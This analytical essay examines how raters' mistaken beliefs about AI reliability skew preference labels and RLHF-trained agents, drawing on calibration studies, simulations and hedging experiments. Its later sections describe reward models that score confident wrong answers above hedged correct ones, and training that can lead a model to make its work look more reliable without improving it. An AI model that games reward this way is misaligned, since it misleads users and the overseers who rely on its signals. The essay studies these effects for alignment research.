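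A briefing can still help if raters only partly absorb it. A rater whose estimate falls from 95% to 80% will choose acting 27% of the time instead of 97%. If the estimate falls only to 90%, the rater will still choose acting 88% of the time. The developer can check how much raters absorbed by asking for their estimates after the briefing. If those estimates are still wrong, the developer can take them into account when inferring what raters want, and will have a smaller error to correct than if it had told them nothing.

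### Raters who no longer resemble users

Briefed raters know things that most users don't, so they become worse at predicting how users will first react. A developer that wants to predict that reaction should keep some raters unbriefed. But to decide how the agent should behave, the developer needs raters who share users' values, such as how much they mind losing a database or being interrupted for two minutes. A good briefing doesn't change those values.

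The developer can also inform the users. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises companies to explain to new users what an AI product can do, what it can't, and how it may change. The agent could, for example, give its success rate whenever it asks a user to confirm a change.

### New models and old labels

What raters are told about a model becomes less accurate with each new version. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling people who give feedback when a model has changed, so that they can adjust their expectations. The information raters need can change even within one training run. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters' beliefs would ideally match what the agent can achieve after training on their labels. Because this is difficult to know in advance, they suggest using runs of the current agent instead.

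Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time in the first round of labelling and 90% in the second. At 90%, acting is worth 7 and asking is worth 5. Almost all raters who know the current rate will choose asking in the first round, and 88% will choose acting in the second. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from the two rounds, the reward model scores asking slightly higher, and the agent keeps interrupting people when it should act.

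Dropping the first-round labels would fix this, but the developer may be able to keep them if it recorded the success rate it told each rater. If it told raters different rates for different kinds of database, it can estimate how much they value success, failure and asking, and then predict what they would choose at 90%. Briefing raters therefore gives the developer much of the information about their beliefs that it needs to infer their preferences, provided they believed the figures.

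A briefing costs less per label when each rater supplies more labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour, which came to $3.75 for the version with a reworded question and $7.50 for the version with training, because participants took about half as long without training. At that rate, a 15-minute briefing for the 6,400 raters behind the HelpSteer3 dataset would cost about $24,000, or 20 cents for each of the roughly 121,000 labels that its developers kept. That is about 19 kept labels per rater, and with 1,000 each, the briefing would cost less than half a cent per label. Correcting labels afterward also costs money, since raters have to take a calibration test or state their beliefs, and each new model may require another test. With either approach, the developer has to measure the agent's success rate.

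A briefing can't correct labels that the developer has already collected. If the developer can recreate the task, it could let the agent finish the work in the old segments and then ask for a new label, much as Liang and colleagues' evaluator waits for the outcome. An AI judge could provide the new labels cheaply, but they would reflect its preferences instead of the original raters'.

The developer could also have people relabel a sample of the old comparisons. If it has 10,000 comparisons between acting and asking, it might brief a group of raters on the success rate and have them relabel 500 chosen at random, which would estimate the share favouring acting to within about 4 percentage points. New raters may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the briefing, so a second group should relabel the same 500 without it. If the two groups choose alike, the developer has little reason to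 think that knowing the success rate would have changed the old labels. If 97% of the unbriefed group's choices favour acting and almost none of the briefed group's do, the developer should stop using the old labels for this decision or pay to collect them again.

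## Do raters misjudge AI, and in which direction?

Briefing raters, like every other correction, is worth the effort only if raters are wrong about AI. For decades, psychologists have studied how people respond to machine advice, and their best-known results seem to conflict. Depending on the experiment, people avoid algorithms, prefer them, or follow them blindly.

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the experiments by what they measured. Some measured whether people prefer a machine's advice to a person's, and others whether people accept a machine's output without checking it. A smaller number asked people how accurate the machine was and compared their answers with its actual accuracy. Only this last kind can show that people hold a false belief.

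If a human administrator succeeds at 50% of database changes and an agent at 60%, a manager is right to prefer the agent, and may know both figures exactly. A rater who approves the agent's work without reading it may also know that it fails 40% of the time. If the rater earns 50 cents for a comparison and reading the change takes 20 minutes, skipping the reading makes sense for the rater but makes the label worse. Paying this rater for the extra time would improve the label more than a briefing on the failure rate.

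### Preference before and after people see errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and reported five experiments with 2,367 people. In one of them, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how real business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned people to make 15 practice forecasts with feedback, watch the model make 15, do both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

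People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, although it was the better choice in every experiment. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% larger on a task about ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and human ones, 83% saw the model do better. Even those people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller of the two airline experiments this difference could have been due to chance.

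These choices suggest that people underrated the model, but their stated beliefs are more complicated. In the larger airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 1,036 people how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right and how far off it would be on average.

| | Exact ranks expected, out of 50 | Average error expected, in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw no forecasts | 30.4 | 5.1 |
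| People who made their own forecasts | 25.2 | 4.9 |
| People who watched the model | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| People who did both | 15.8 | 6.5 |
| The model's actual performance | 6.0 | 4.3 |

Every group greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right and slightly underestimated how close it would usually come. Watching the model made people's estimates of how often it would be exactly right much more accurate, but it made them even more pessimistic about its average error. Whether they trusted the model too much therefore depends on the task. Someone with these beliefs would trust it too much with a database change, which either works or fails, and slightly too little with a sales forecast, where a near miss is still useful.

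Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the choices either. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't watched it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people like human forecasts because they vary more and so have a better chance of being exceptionally accurate. A taste for risk is a value, so a developer has no reason to correct it. But this explanation doesn't fit the airline experiment well, since every group there thought the model more likely than a person to get a rank exactly right.

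Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them advice, and let them revise the guess. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

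Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labelled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the first label and 149 with the second. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

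The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In a version of the airline task without feedback, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to favour the model, or were indifferent, before they saw its results. People seem to favour algorithms at first and lose confidence quickly when they see errors.

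People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 671 people, the algorithm averaged guesses from 314 earlier participants. A participant's own guess would add almost nothing to that average, so people should have given the advice a weight close to 1, but they gave it 0.34. They gave advice from a single stranger a weight of 0.24, which was closer to the appropriate weight of about 0.5.

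Experts underused algorithmic advice more than other people did. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on forecasts that included two geopolitical events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. A developer who recruits specialists may therefore get raters who know the subject better but trust AI too little.

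### Preferences across many kinds of task

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favour AI over humans when AI seems more capable than people at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held and 0.50 in favour of humans where at least one didn't.

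Neither effect is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random person judging the AI gives a higher rating than a random person judging the human about 58% of the time. At −0.50, the figure is about 36%. Results also vary widely within each category. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, an analysis without eight outliers again found an average of 0.27 for tasks that met both conditions, but 80% of new results would be expected to fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.67. A developer therefore can't safely infer the preferences of a particular group of raters from the type of task.

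"More capable" here means perceived as more capable. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context. The participants' own beliefs could have differed from the coders' ratings, and the analysis does not test whether anyone's perception was correct. MIT Sloan gives skin cancer diagnosis as a task where AI has done at least as well as people, yet patients hesitate to rely on it because they want individual attention. A patient who knows the AI's record and still wants a doctor holds no false belief, and treating that preference as an error to correct would override what the patient values.

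Raters' leanings could point in opposite directions within one preference dataset. The same person might favour confident action from an agent reconciling accounts but dislike a chatbot giving advice on a bereavement. A single adjustment for "trust in AI" would then make the labels for one of these tasks worse.

The studies are also old by the standards of the field. The articles in the analysis, which include both *Algorithm Aversion* and *Algorithm appreciation*, appeared between 2000 and 2022 and cover topics such as hiring algorithms, service robots and automated investment advice. Almost none of the participants could have formed an opinion of the language models that raters now judge.

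### Accepting advice without checking it

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits and similar workplaces, where a computer monitors equipment and alerts the operator. Operators make an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer didn't report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. A rater makes an omission error by overlooking a bug because the agent's own tests reported none, and a commission error by choosing the worse of two answers because an AI grader recommended it.

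Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested people on a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the aid, because students with the aid monitored the systems less closely and so missed failures they would otherwise have caught.

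The experiment measured errors, which can have several causes besides overestimating the computer. A student may have known the aid sometimes failed and still left it the tedious job of watching dials. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can obscure these different causes and lead to ineffective remedies, since training and new procedures don't address all of them.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other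 half. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who saw the real recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the planted errors affected scores only on the three altered cases, the unadjusted loss on those cases was about 23 points. Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy with 72 physicians.

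The drop in scores may have little to do with AI, since a colleague's misleading note or a textbook error might have lowered them just as much. The researchers would have needed a third group who saw the same planted errors attributed to a person, as Logg and colleagues did when they changed only the label on their advice. Without that group, the trial shows that wrong advice harms diagnosis, but not that doctors defer to AI more than to other sources.

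The trial also gives little evidence that the doctors overestimated GPT-4o. The researchers didn't compare the doctors' beliefs about its accuracy with its actual accuracy. Because they planted errors in its advice, even a doctor with an accurate belief about GPT-4o would have expected better advice than the altered version gave. The result is a good reason to make raters check important answers, whatever they believe about the model.

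### How accurate people think language models are

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured beliefs about accuracy directly. Each of 301 participants, recruited online, saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions came from a standard test of academic and professional knowledge and were answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The short-answer questions were trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

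The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer and which users normally don't see. They used a measure called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the N estimates into bands, such as 80–90%. For each band b, they took the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by n_b, the number of estimates in the band. If people gave 90% to a set of answers of which only 60% were right, the gap would be 0.3. The calibration error was much larger for participants' estimates than for the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the answers were right.

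Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75–78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This may matter more for preference labels than average overconfidence does, because a rater has to choose between two answers. If 60% of answers are right, a rater who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is accurate on average but has no basis for choosing between two of them.

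In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that the wording of the model's explanations strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. People trusted answers less when the explanation began by saying that the model wasn't sure. They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better. Part of what looks like a false belief about AI is therefore a response to how a particular answer is written.

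Someone who overestimated the model's accuracy could still do better by accepting its answer than by overruling it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The choice of questions complicates the finding of overconfidence. The researchers selected questions to cover the models' confidence levels roughly evenly, so many were ones the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its set correctly. A participant might have judged its accuracy on exam questions in general fairly well and still have been too optimistic about this set.

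People also have to predict how a model will do on questions they haven't seen it answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* describes a survey of 18,972 such predictions across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. This is consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people learn quickly from a machine's mistakes.

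Some of the predictions were wrong because the model made mistakes that would be surprising in a person. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another worded almost identically. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

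The researchers then scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations, with different penalties for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored highest for a user who would rely on a model whenever its chance of being right seemed above 50%, and for one who required 90%. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. The gap is small and the scores depend on a statistical estimate of people's beliefs, but they suggest that a more capable model can encourage more misplaced trust when errors are very harmful. In the database example, where acting is worthwhile above 83%, GPT-4 would probably still have scored highest.

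More recent work suggests that models share some of their users' overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercially available models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A rater who took a model's confidence at face value would therefore trust it too much on hard questions and too little on the easiest ones.

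Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes errors in both directions. Some people dismiss a model as "just autocomplete", which can lead them to ignore what it achieves when connected to a search engine or a program that runs code. Others treat it as close to a human mind and take its fluency as a sign of understanding. The paper classifies these misconceptions but doesn't estimate how many people hold them. It shows how one rater could distrust a program that has passed every test while another trusts a quotation the model invented.

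### Which reliability counts

A developer who calls a belief about AI false needs a true figure to compare it with, and a single model can have several true figures. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people had to identify the underlying condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do, such as whether to seek care. They used either one of three language models or any source they liked.

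| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a language model did no better than those who used other sources. The researchers attribute this to how people and models interacted, which neither tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients had predicted.

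A rater who believes that these models identify the condition 95% of the time is right about the models alone but far too optimistic about the public's results when using them. Suppose the rater compares a chatbot that names a condition at once with one that first asks about symptoms, and that the values from the database example apply. At the models' own success rate of 94.9%, answering at once is worth 8.5, more than the 5 for asking. At the public's rate of 34.5%, it is worth −9.7. A briefing that accurately quoted the models' own test scores would therefore push raters towards the worse chatbot.

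The relevant figure for training is how well the finished system will serve its users on the tasks they bring to it. If patients will use the chatbot alone, their results are the right guide. If trained nurses will enter complete information, the models' own scores may be closer. Training could also improve users' results, for example by teaching the chatbot to ask better questions. Developers can only estimate the final figure before training ends, but they can avoid replacing it with a test score from a different setting.

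Whether raters misjudge AI can depend as much on the definition of success as on the setting. Medical Economics reports on research in which models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete patient information. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before settling on one. A doctor who calls these models reliable and one who calls them unreliable could both be right, because they may be judging different tasks. Their disagreement would appear in the labels as a difference in preference, and a developer would be wrong to correct one doctor using the figure that supports the other.

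Models' reliability also changes faster than people's impressions of it. Steyvers and colleagues took some of their exam questions from study material for the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-3.5 got just over half of its selected set right. Language models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. The question sets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but someone who learned from GPT-3.5 to expect frequent errors would be far too sceptical of a current model on this kind of exam. Someone who always expected models to get 75% of such questions right would have overtrusted a model that scored 55% and would undertrust one that scores 95%.

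People could easily carry an impression of one AI system over to another. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a radiology experiment with two AI assistants. GPT-4o, working from the original chest images, was right 27% of the time. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time. GPT-5 had easier material, so not all of the improvement is due to the model. A radiologist who had used only GPT-4o would still underestimate GPT-5, and one who had used only GPT-5 might expect too much from a model that has to read the images itself.

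### What is known about paid raters

Almost none of this evidence comes from people who were producing preference labels. Dietvorst et al. and Logg et al. mostly studied students and online crowdworkers. Steyvers et al. and the survey of people's predictions used crowdworkers from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants. These workers are the closest to raters, since some developers hire through similar sites, but they were asked to estimate accuracy and had no reason to think their answers would train a model.

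Experience could make raters better or worse judges of AI than these participants. In the airline experiment, people who watched ten forecasts roughly halved their overestimate of how often the model would be exactly right, and a rater may read thousands of outputs. But the people in the experiment learned the true answer after every forecast, while a rater who picks the better of two research summaries may never find out that it contained an invented figure. Without feedback, reading more outputs could simply make the rater more comfortable with fluent ones.

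The evidence doesn't support assuming that raters generally trust AI too much. Raters are most likely to overestimate AI when its answers are hard to check and come with long, confident explanations. They are more likely to be too sceptical if they are specialists, or if models have improved since they last paid attention. Both errors could occur in the same dataset, so a developer has to test its own raters' calibration on the kind of task they label.

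Steyvers and colleagues paid participants $8 each to judge 40 multiple-choice questions, so a similar test of 300 raters would cost about $2,400 in payments. The developer would learn whether the raters overestimate or underestimate the model on those tasks, and whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

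## How far mistaken beliefs change labels and trained models

A calibration test measures how wrong raters are about a model, but not how much harm the error does. A false belief harms the trained model only if it changes which outputs raters choose and those choices then change what the model does. Dandekar and colleagues examined both steps with a theorem, a simulation and an experiment on people.

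### Putting the rater's belief into the formula

In their belief-based preference model, the chance that a rater prefers segment 1 of an agent's work to segment 2 is

P(1 over 2) = σ(α[Σ₁ γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ₂ γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ)])

Each sum adds the advantages of the actions in one segment, calculated for the policy the rater expects the agent to follow after training. α is the usual scale factor, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The regret model has the same form but assumes the rater expects a perfect agent.

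In the cliff-road example, even a car that copies the video exactly can make a mistake on the next stretch of road, which the rater never saw. A rater who expects an unsteady car allows for this danger when labeling, but if the trained car turns out to be excellent, it takes a needless detour because of that label.

Dandekar and colleagues define ideal beliefs as those that would lead raters to label a fixed set of pairs in a way that produces the best agent. The best agent is the one with the highest expected return that any labels for those pairs could produce. If the agent could learn any behaviour and received unlimited noise-free labels, raters should assume that it will act perfectly. If its data or abilities are limited, they should judge by the best it can achieve.

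### A limit on the loss

The theorem concerns a rater whose belief about the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal belief by δ. If J is an agent's expected return, then

J(agent trained on this rater's labels) ≥ J(best trained agent) − δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, for example, an error of 1 costs at most 10. The theorem assumes that each segment contains a single action, that labels contain no noise, and that the agent learns a separate choice for every state and obeys every label. The proof has four steps:

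1. In each state, the agent takes whichever action the rater believes has the highest value.
2. If δ is large enough, the misjudged action moves to the top, and the agent now takes it. Its behaviour in every other state stays the same.
3. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, gives the change in return as d/(1 − γ) × [Q(misjudged action) − Q(best action)]. Here d is the share of its time that the agent spends in that state, with later steps counting for less, and Q is an action's true value if the best trained agent takes over afterwards.
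4. The bracket is at least −δ and d is at most 1, so the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ).

The last step does not follow from the definitions as written. δ measures the distance between two beliefs, but the bracket compares true values. The misjudged action overtakes the best one only if δ is at least as large as the gap between them in the ideal belief, so δ limits the loss only if that gap equals the gap in their true values. Dandekar and colleagues call ideal beliefs accurate, but their definition requires only that the beliefs lead to the right labels.

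In the database example, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, so acting at once is worth −2, while asking is worth 5. A rater who believes the success rate is 83% values acting at 4.9 and chooses asking. That label produces the best agent, so the belief counts as ideal even though it is 23 points too high. A rater who believes the rate is 84% values acting at 5.2 and chooses acting. The two raters' values for acting differ by only 0.3, so the theorem allows a loss of 0.3/(1 − γ). But an agent that faces this choice at every step and always acts loses 7/(1 − γ).

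Requiring ideal beliefs to match the true values under the best trained policy repairs the theorem. The rater who believes 84% is then wrong by 7.2, and the loss of 7 per step is within the limit. Under the repaired theorem, a single error causes a loss no larger than the error itself at each step where it matters. If raters misjudge both options in the same state, the errors can add up. A rater who overvalues acting by 4 and undervalues asking by 4 will choose acting, which leads to a loss of 7 per step. The paper's version for several errors counts only the largest, so it holds only when the errors are in different states.

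The example also shows why the size of raters' errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. A rater who believes the figure is 10% when it is really 60% still gives the same label, but one who believes it is 84% when it is really 83% gives the opposite label. A developer therefore needs to know whether the believed and true figures fall on opposite sides of the point where the rater's choice changes.

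Dandekar and colleagues also give a tighter limit based on how much time the agent spends in each state. With γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss from an error of 1 in a state that takes up 1% of the agent's time falls from 10 to 0.1. They consider noisy labels too, which make the agent's behaviour change gradually instead of suddenly. If an agent trained on ideal labels would take a risky action 10% of the time, overvaluing that action by 1 raises that to 23% when α is 1.

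Neither result covers neural networks, which do not learn a separate choice for each state. A label about changing databases could also alter how a language model sends emails, so an error in that label could do more damage than the theorem allows.

### Simulated raters in a grid

Dandekar and colleagues built a seven-by-seven grid to study agents that cannot act perfectly. The agent receives a reward of 200 for reaching the goal and −200 for falling off a cliff. Two cliff squares lie on the straight line from start to goal, so the shortest safe route passes beside them. The agent sometimes moves at random, and this noise represents anything that limits its performance. Artificial raters, each assuming a particular level of noise, compared 100 random runs using the belief-based formula. The table gives the trained agent's average return, with 95% confidence intervals.

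| Noise that raters assumed | Agent with no noise | Agent with 10% noise | Agent with 30% noise | Agent with 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 ± 0.05 | 3.11 ± 0.15 | −4.07 ± 0.21 | −8.45 ± 0.26 |
| 10% | 3.49 ± 0.07 | 1.47 ± 0.17 | −4.92 ± 0.22 | −10.91 ± 0.32 |
| 30% | 1.71 ± 0.05 | −0.88 ± 0.14 | −3.70 ± 0.19 | −8.18 ± 0.26 |
| 50% | 3.47 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.11 | −4.14 ± 0.22 | −7.36 ± 0.25 |

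Raters with the correct belief produced the best agent when the noise was 0%, 30% or 50%. At 30%, their lead over raters who assumed a perfect agent was small, and the two intervals overlap. At 10%, raters who wrongly assumed a perfect agent produced a clearly better agent than raters with the correct belief, by 3.11 to 1.47.

Raters with more accurate beliefs did not always produce a better agent. When the agent's noise was 50%, raters who assumed 10% produced a worse agent than those who assumed no noise. When the agent was perfect, raters who assumed 50% produced about as good an agent as those who assumed 10%, and a better one than those who assumed 30%. A briefing that only partly corrects raters' beliefs could therefore make the trained agent worse.

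Excessive caution could also do more harm than over-trust in this grid. Assuming 30% noise in a perfect agent reduced the return by 6.2, while the worst case of over-trust reduced it by about 3.6. In the database example, over-trust does more harm, so a developer can't know which error is worse without looking at the task.

These results depend on raters choosing by the formula the researchers proposed. The researchers separately used videos of a simulated car to test whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their labels at all.

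### What a crash video does to people's labels

In the experiment, each participant compared 15 pairs of videos. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but one drove faster and took more risk. For example, one car overtook a slow vehicle while the other stayed behind it. Before the comparisons, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video.

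The researchers recruited 259 people. After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, they analysed 46 people in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups differ, was 0.31, which the paper describes as a small effect. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the good drive).

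The experiment shows that evidence about an agent can change people's labels, at least when the evidence is vivid and the contrast is extreme. We can infer less about their beliefs, because the researchers asked which skills the car should learn, not how likely it was to crash. GPT-4 then rated the written replies for safety, and the ratings were lower after the crash video. But the video may have lowered them simply by making people more afraid.

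Another weakness is that the researchers used only highly confident answers. They wanted to exclude careless responses, but the videos may have affected which answers people felt sure about. Real preference datasets also include many labels from unsure raters. The researchers did not train a car on the labels, so the experiment does not show how much a shift of this size would change an agent's driving.

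### The penalty for admitting doubt

Beliefs about reliability may also affect how raters label language models' answers. A model can answer a question plainly, stress that it is certain, or hedge with words such as "I think" or "maybe". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore did not favor emphatic confidence, but they were less likely to choose an answer that admitted doubt.

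A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger pattern. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the logistic formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, although the hedges in the datasets differed by only about half a percentage point. The researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" without an answer after them, so the scores may exaggerate the penalty for hedging in complete answers.

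Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The versions before RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the version after RLHF did the reverse. Their tests date from 2023, but newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same old reward model and four recent ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". On a task that a reward model can judge, they argue, it should rank the answers in this order:

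correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer also made the models less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on these scores can get a higher reward for a direct but wrong answer than for a correct answer with a warning.

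Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five reward models without collecting new labels. They averaged each model's internal activity separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference as a "direction" that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the model's activity. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

The correction worked less consistently in a second test, which measured whether reward models favour high stated confidence for correct answers and low stated confidence for wrong ones. At full strength, it raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The correction also removes the penalty on hedging whatever its cause, so it would override any raters who dislike hedging for good reasons.

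### False belief or taste?

Raters could penalise hedges for at least three reasons. They may greatly underestimate how likely a hedged answer is to be right. They may correctly believe that it is somewhat less likely to be right than an unhedged one. Or they may dislike the wording because it is longer or sounds evasive.

The second reason has some support. When Zhou and colleagues told nine models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who couldn't check the answers would have been right to favour the emphatic ones, but a rater who treated emphasis as proof would have been wrong about almost half of them.

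Hedges also have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI's answer, in English or their other language, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge more often, so they learn less from a hedge about how sure the speaker is.

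Rathi and colleagues then multiplied how often people relied on emphatic answers by how often GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong on a separate test.

| Language | People relied on emphatic answers | GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | Product, or "overreliance risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
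| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Despite its name, the last column doesn't measure false beliefs, because someone who relies on answers that are right 85% of the time will sometimes be wrong but may understand that risk. The results do show that a developer who pools labels across languages may be combining raters who interpret the same hedge differently. A single correction for hedging could then be too strong in one language and too weak in another.

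An experiment could separate raters' beliefs about AI from their taste in wording. Each pair would contain the same answer in a plain and a hedged wording, padded with neutral words to equal length. Both would be equally correct, so correctness couldn't explain a preference for the plain one. Raters might still take the hedge as a sign of a weaker system that would do worse on other questions. To test for this, the researchers would tell a random half of the raters that the two wordings came from equally accurate systems.

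Suppose raters choose the hedged wording 30% of the time without this information and 42% of the time with it, where 50% would mean indifference. Measured in log-odds, the information removes about three-fifths of the penalty on hedging. If raters believed the information and wouldn't have reacted the same way to any other reassurance, that part of the penalty came from beliefs about the systems and the rest from taste.

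In a second set, each pair would contain two different answers, one hedged and one plain. Before choosing, raters would estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. If hedged answers are right 32% of the time and raters estimate 10%, the belief is false and a developer has reason to correct its effect. If they estimate 32%, they are using the hedge sensibly as evidence. The developer could then improve the labels by showing raters which answers are correct, so they don't have to guess from the wording.

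### How training can enlarge the error

The discussion so far has treated raters' beliefs as fixed, but training can change them because it changes the outputs from which raters form these beliefs. If raters reward work that looks reliable, the model can get more reward by making its work look more reliable, even if the work is no more reliable than before.

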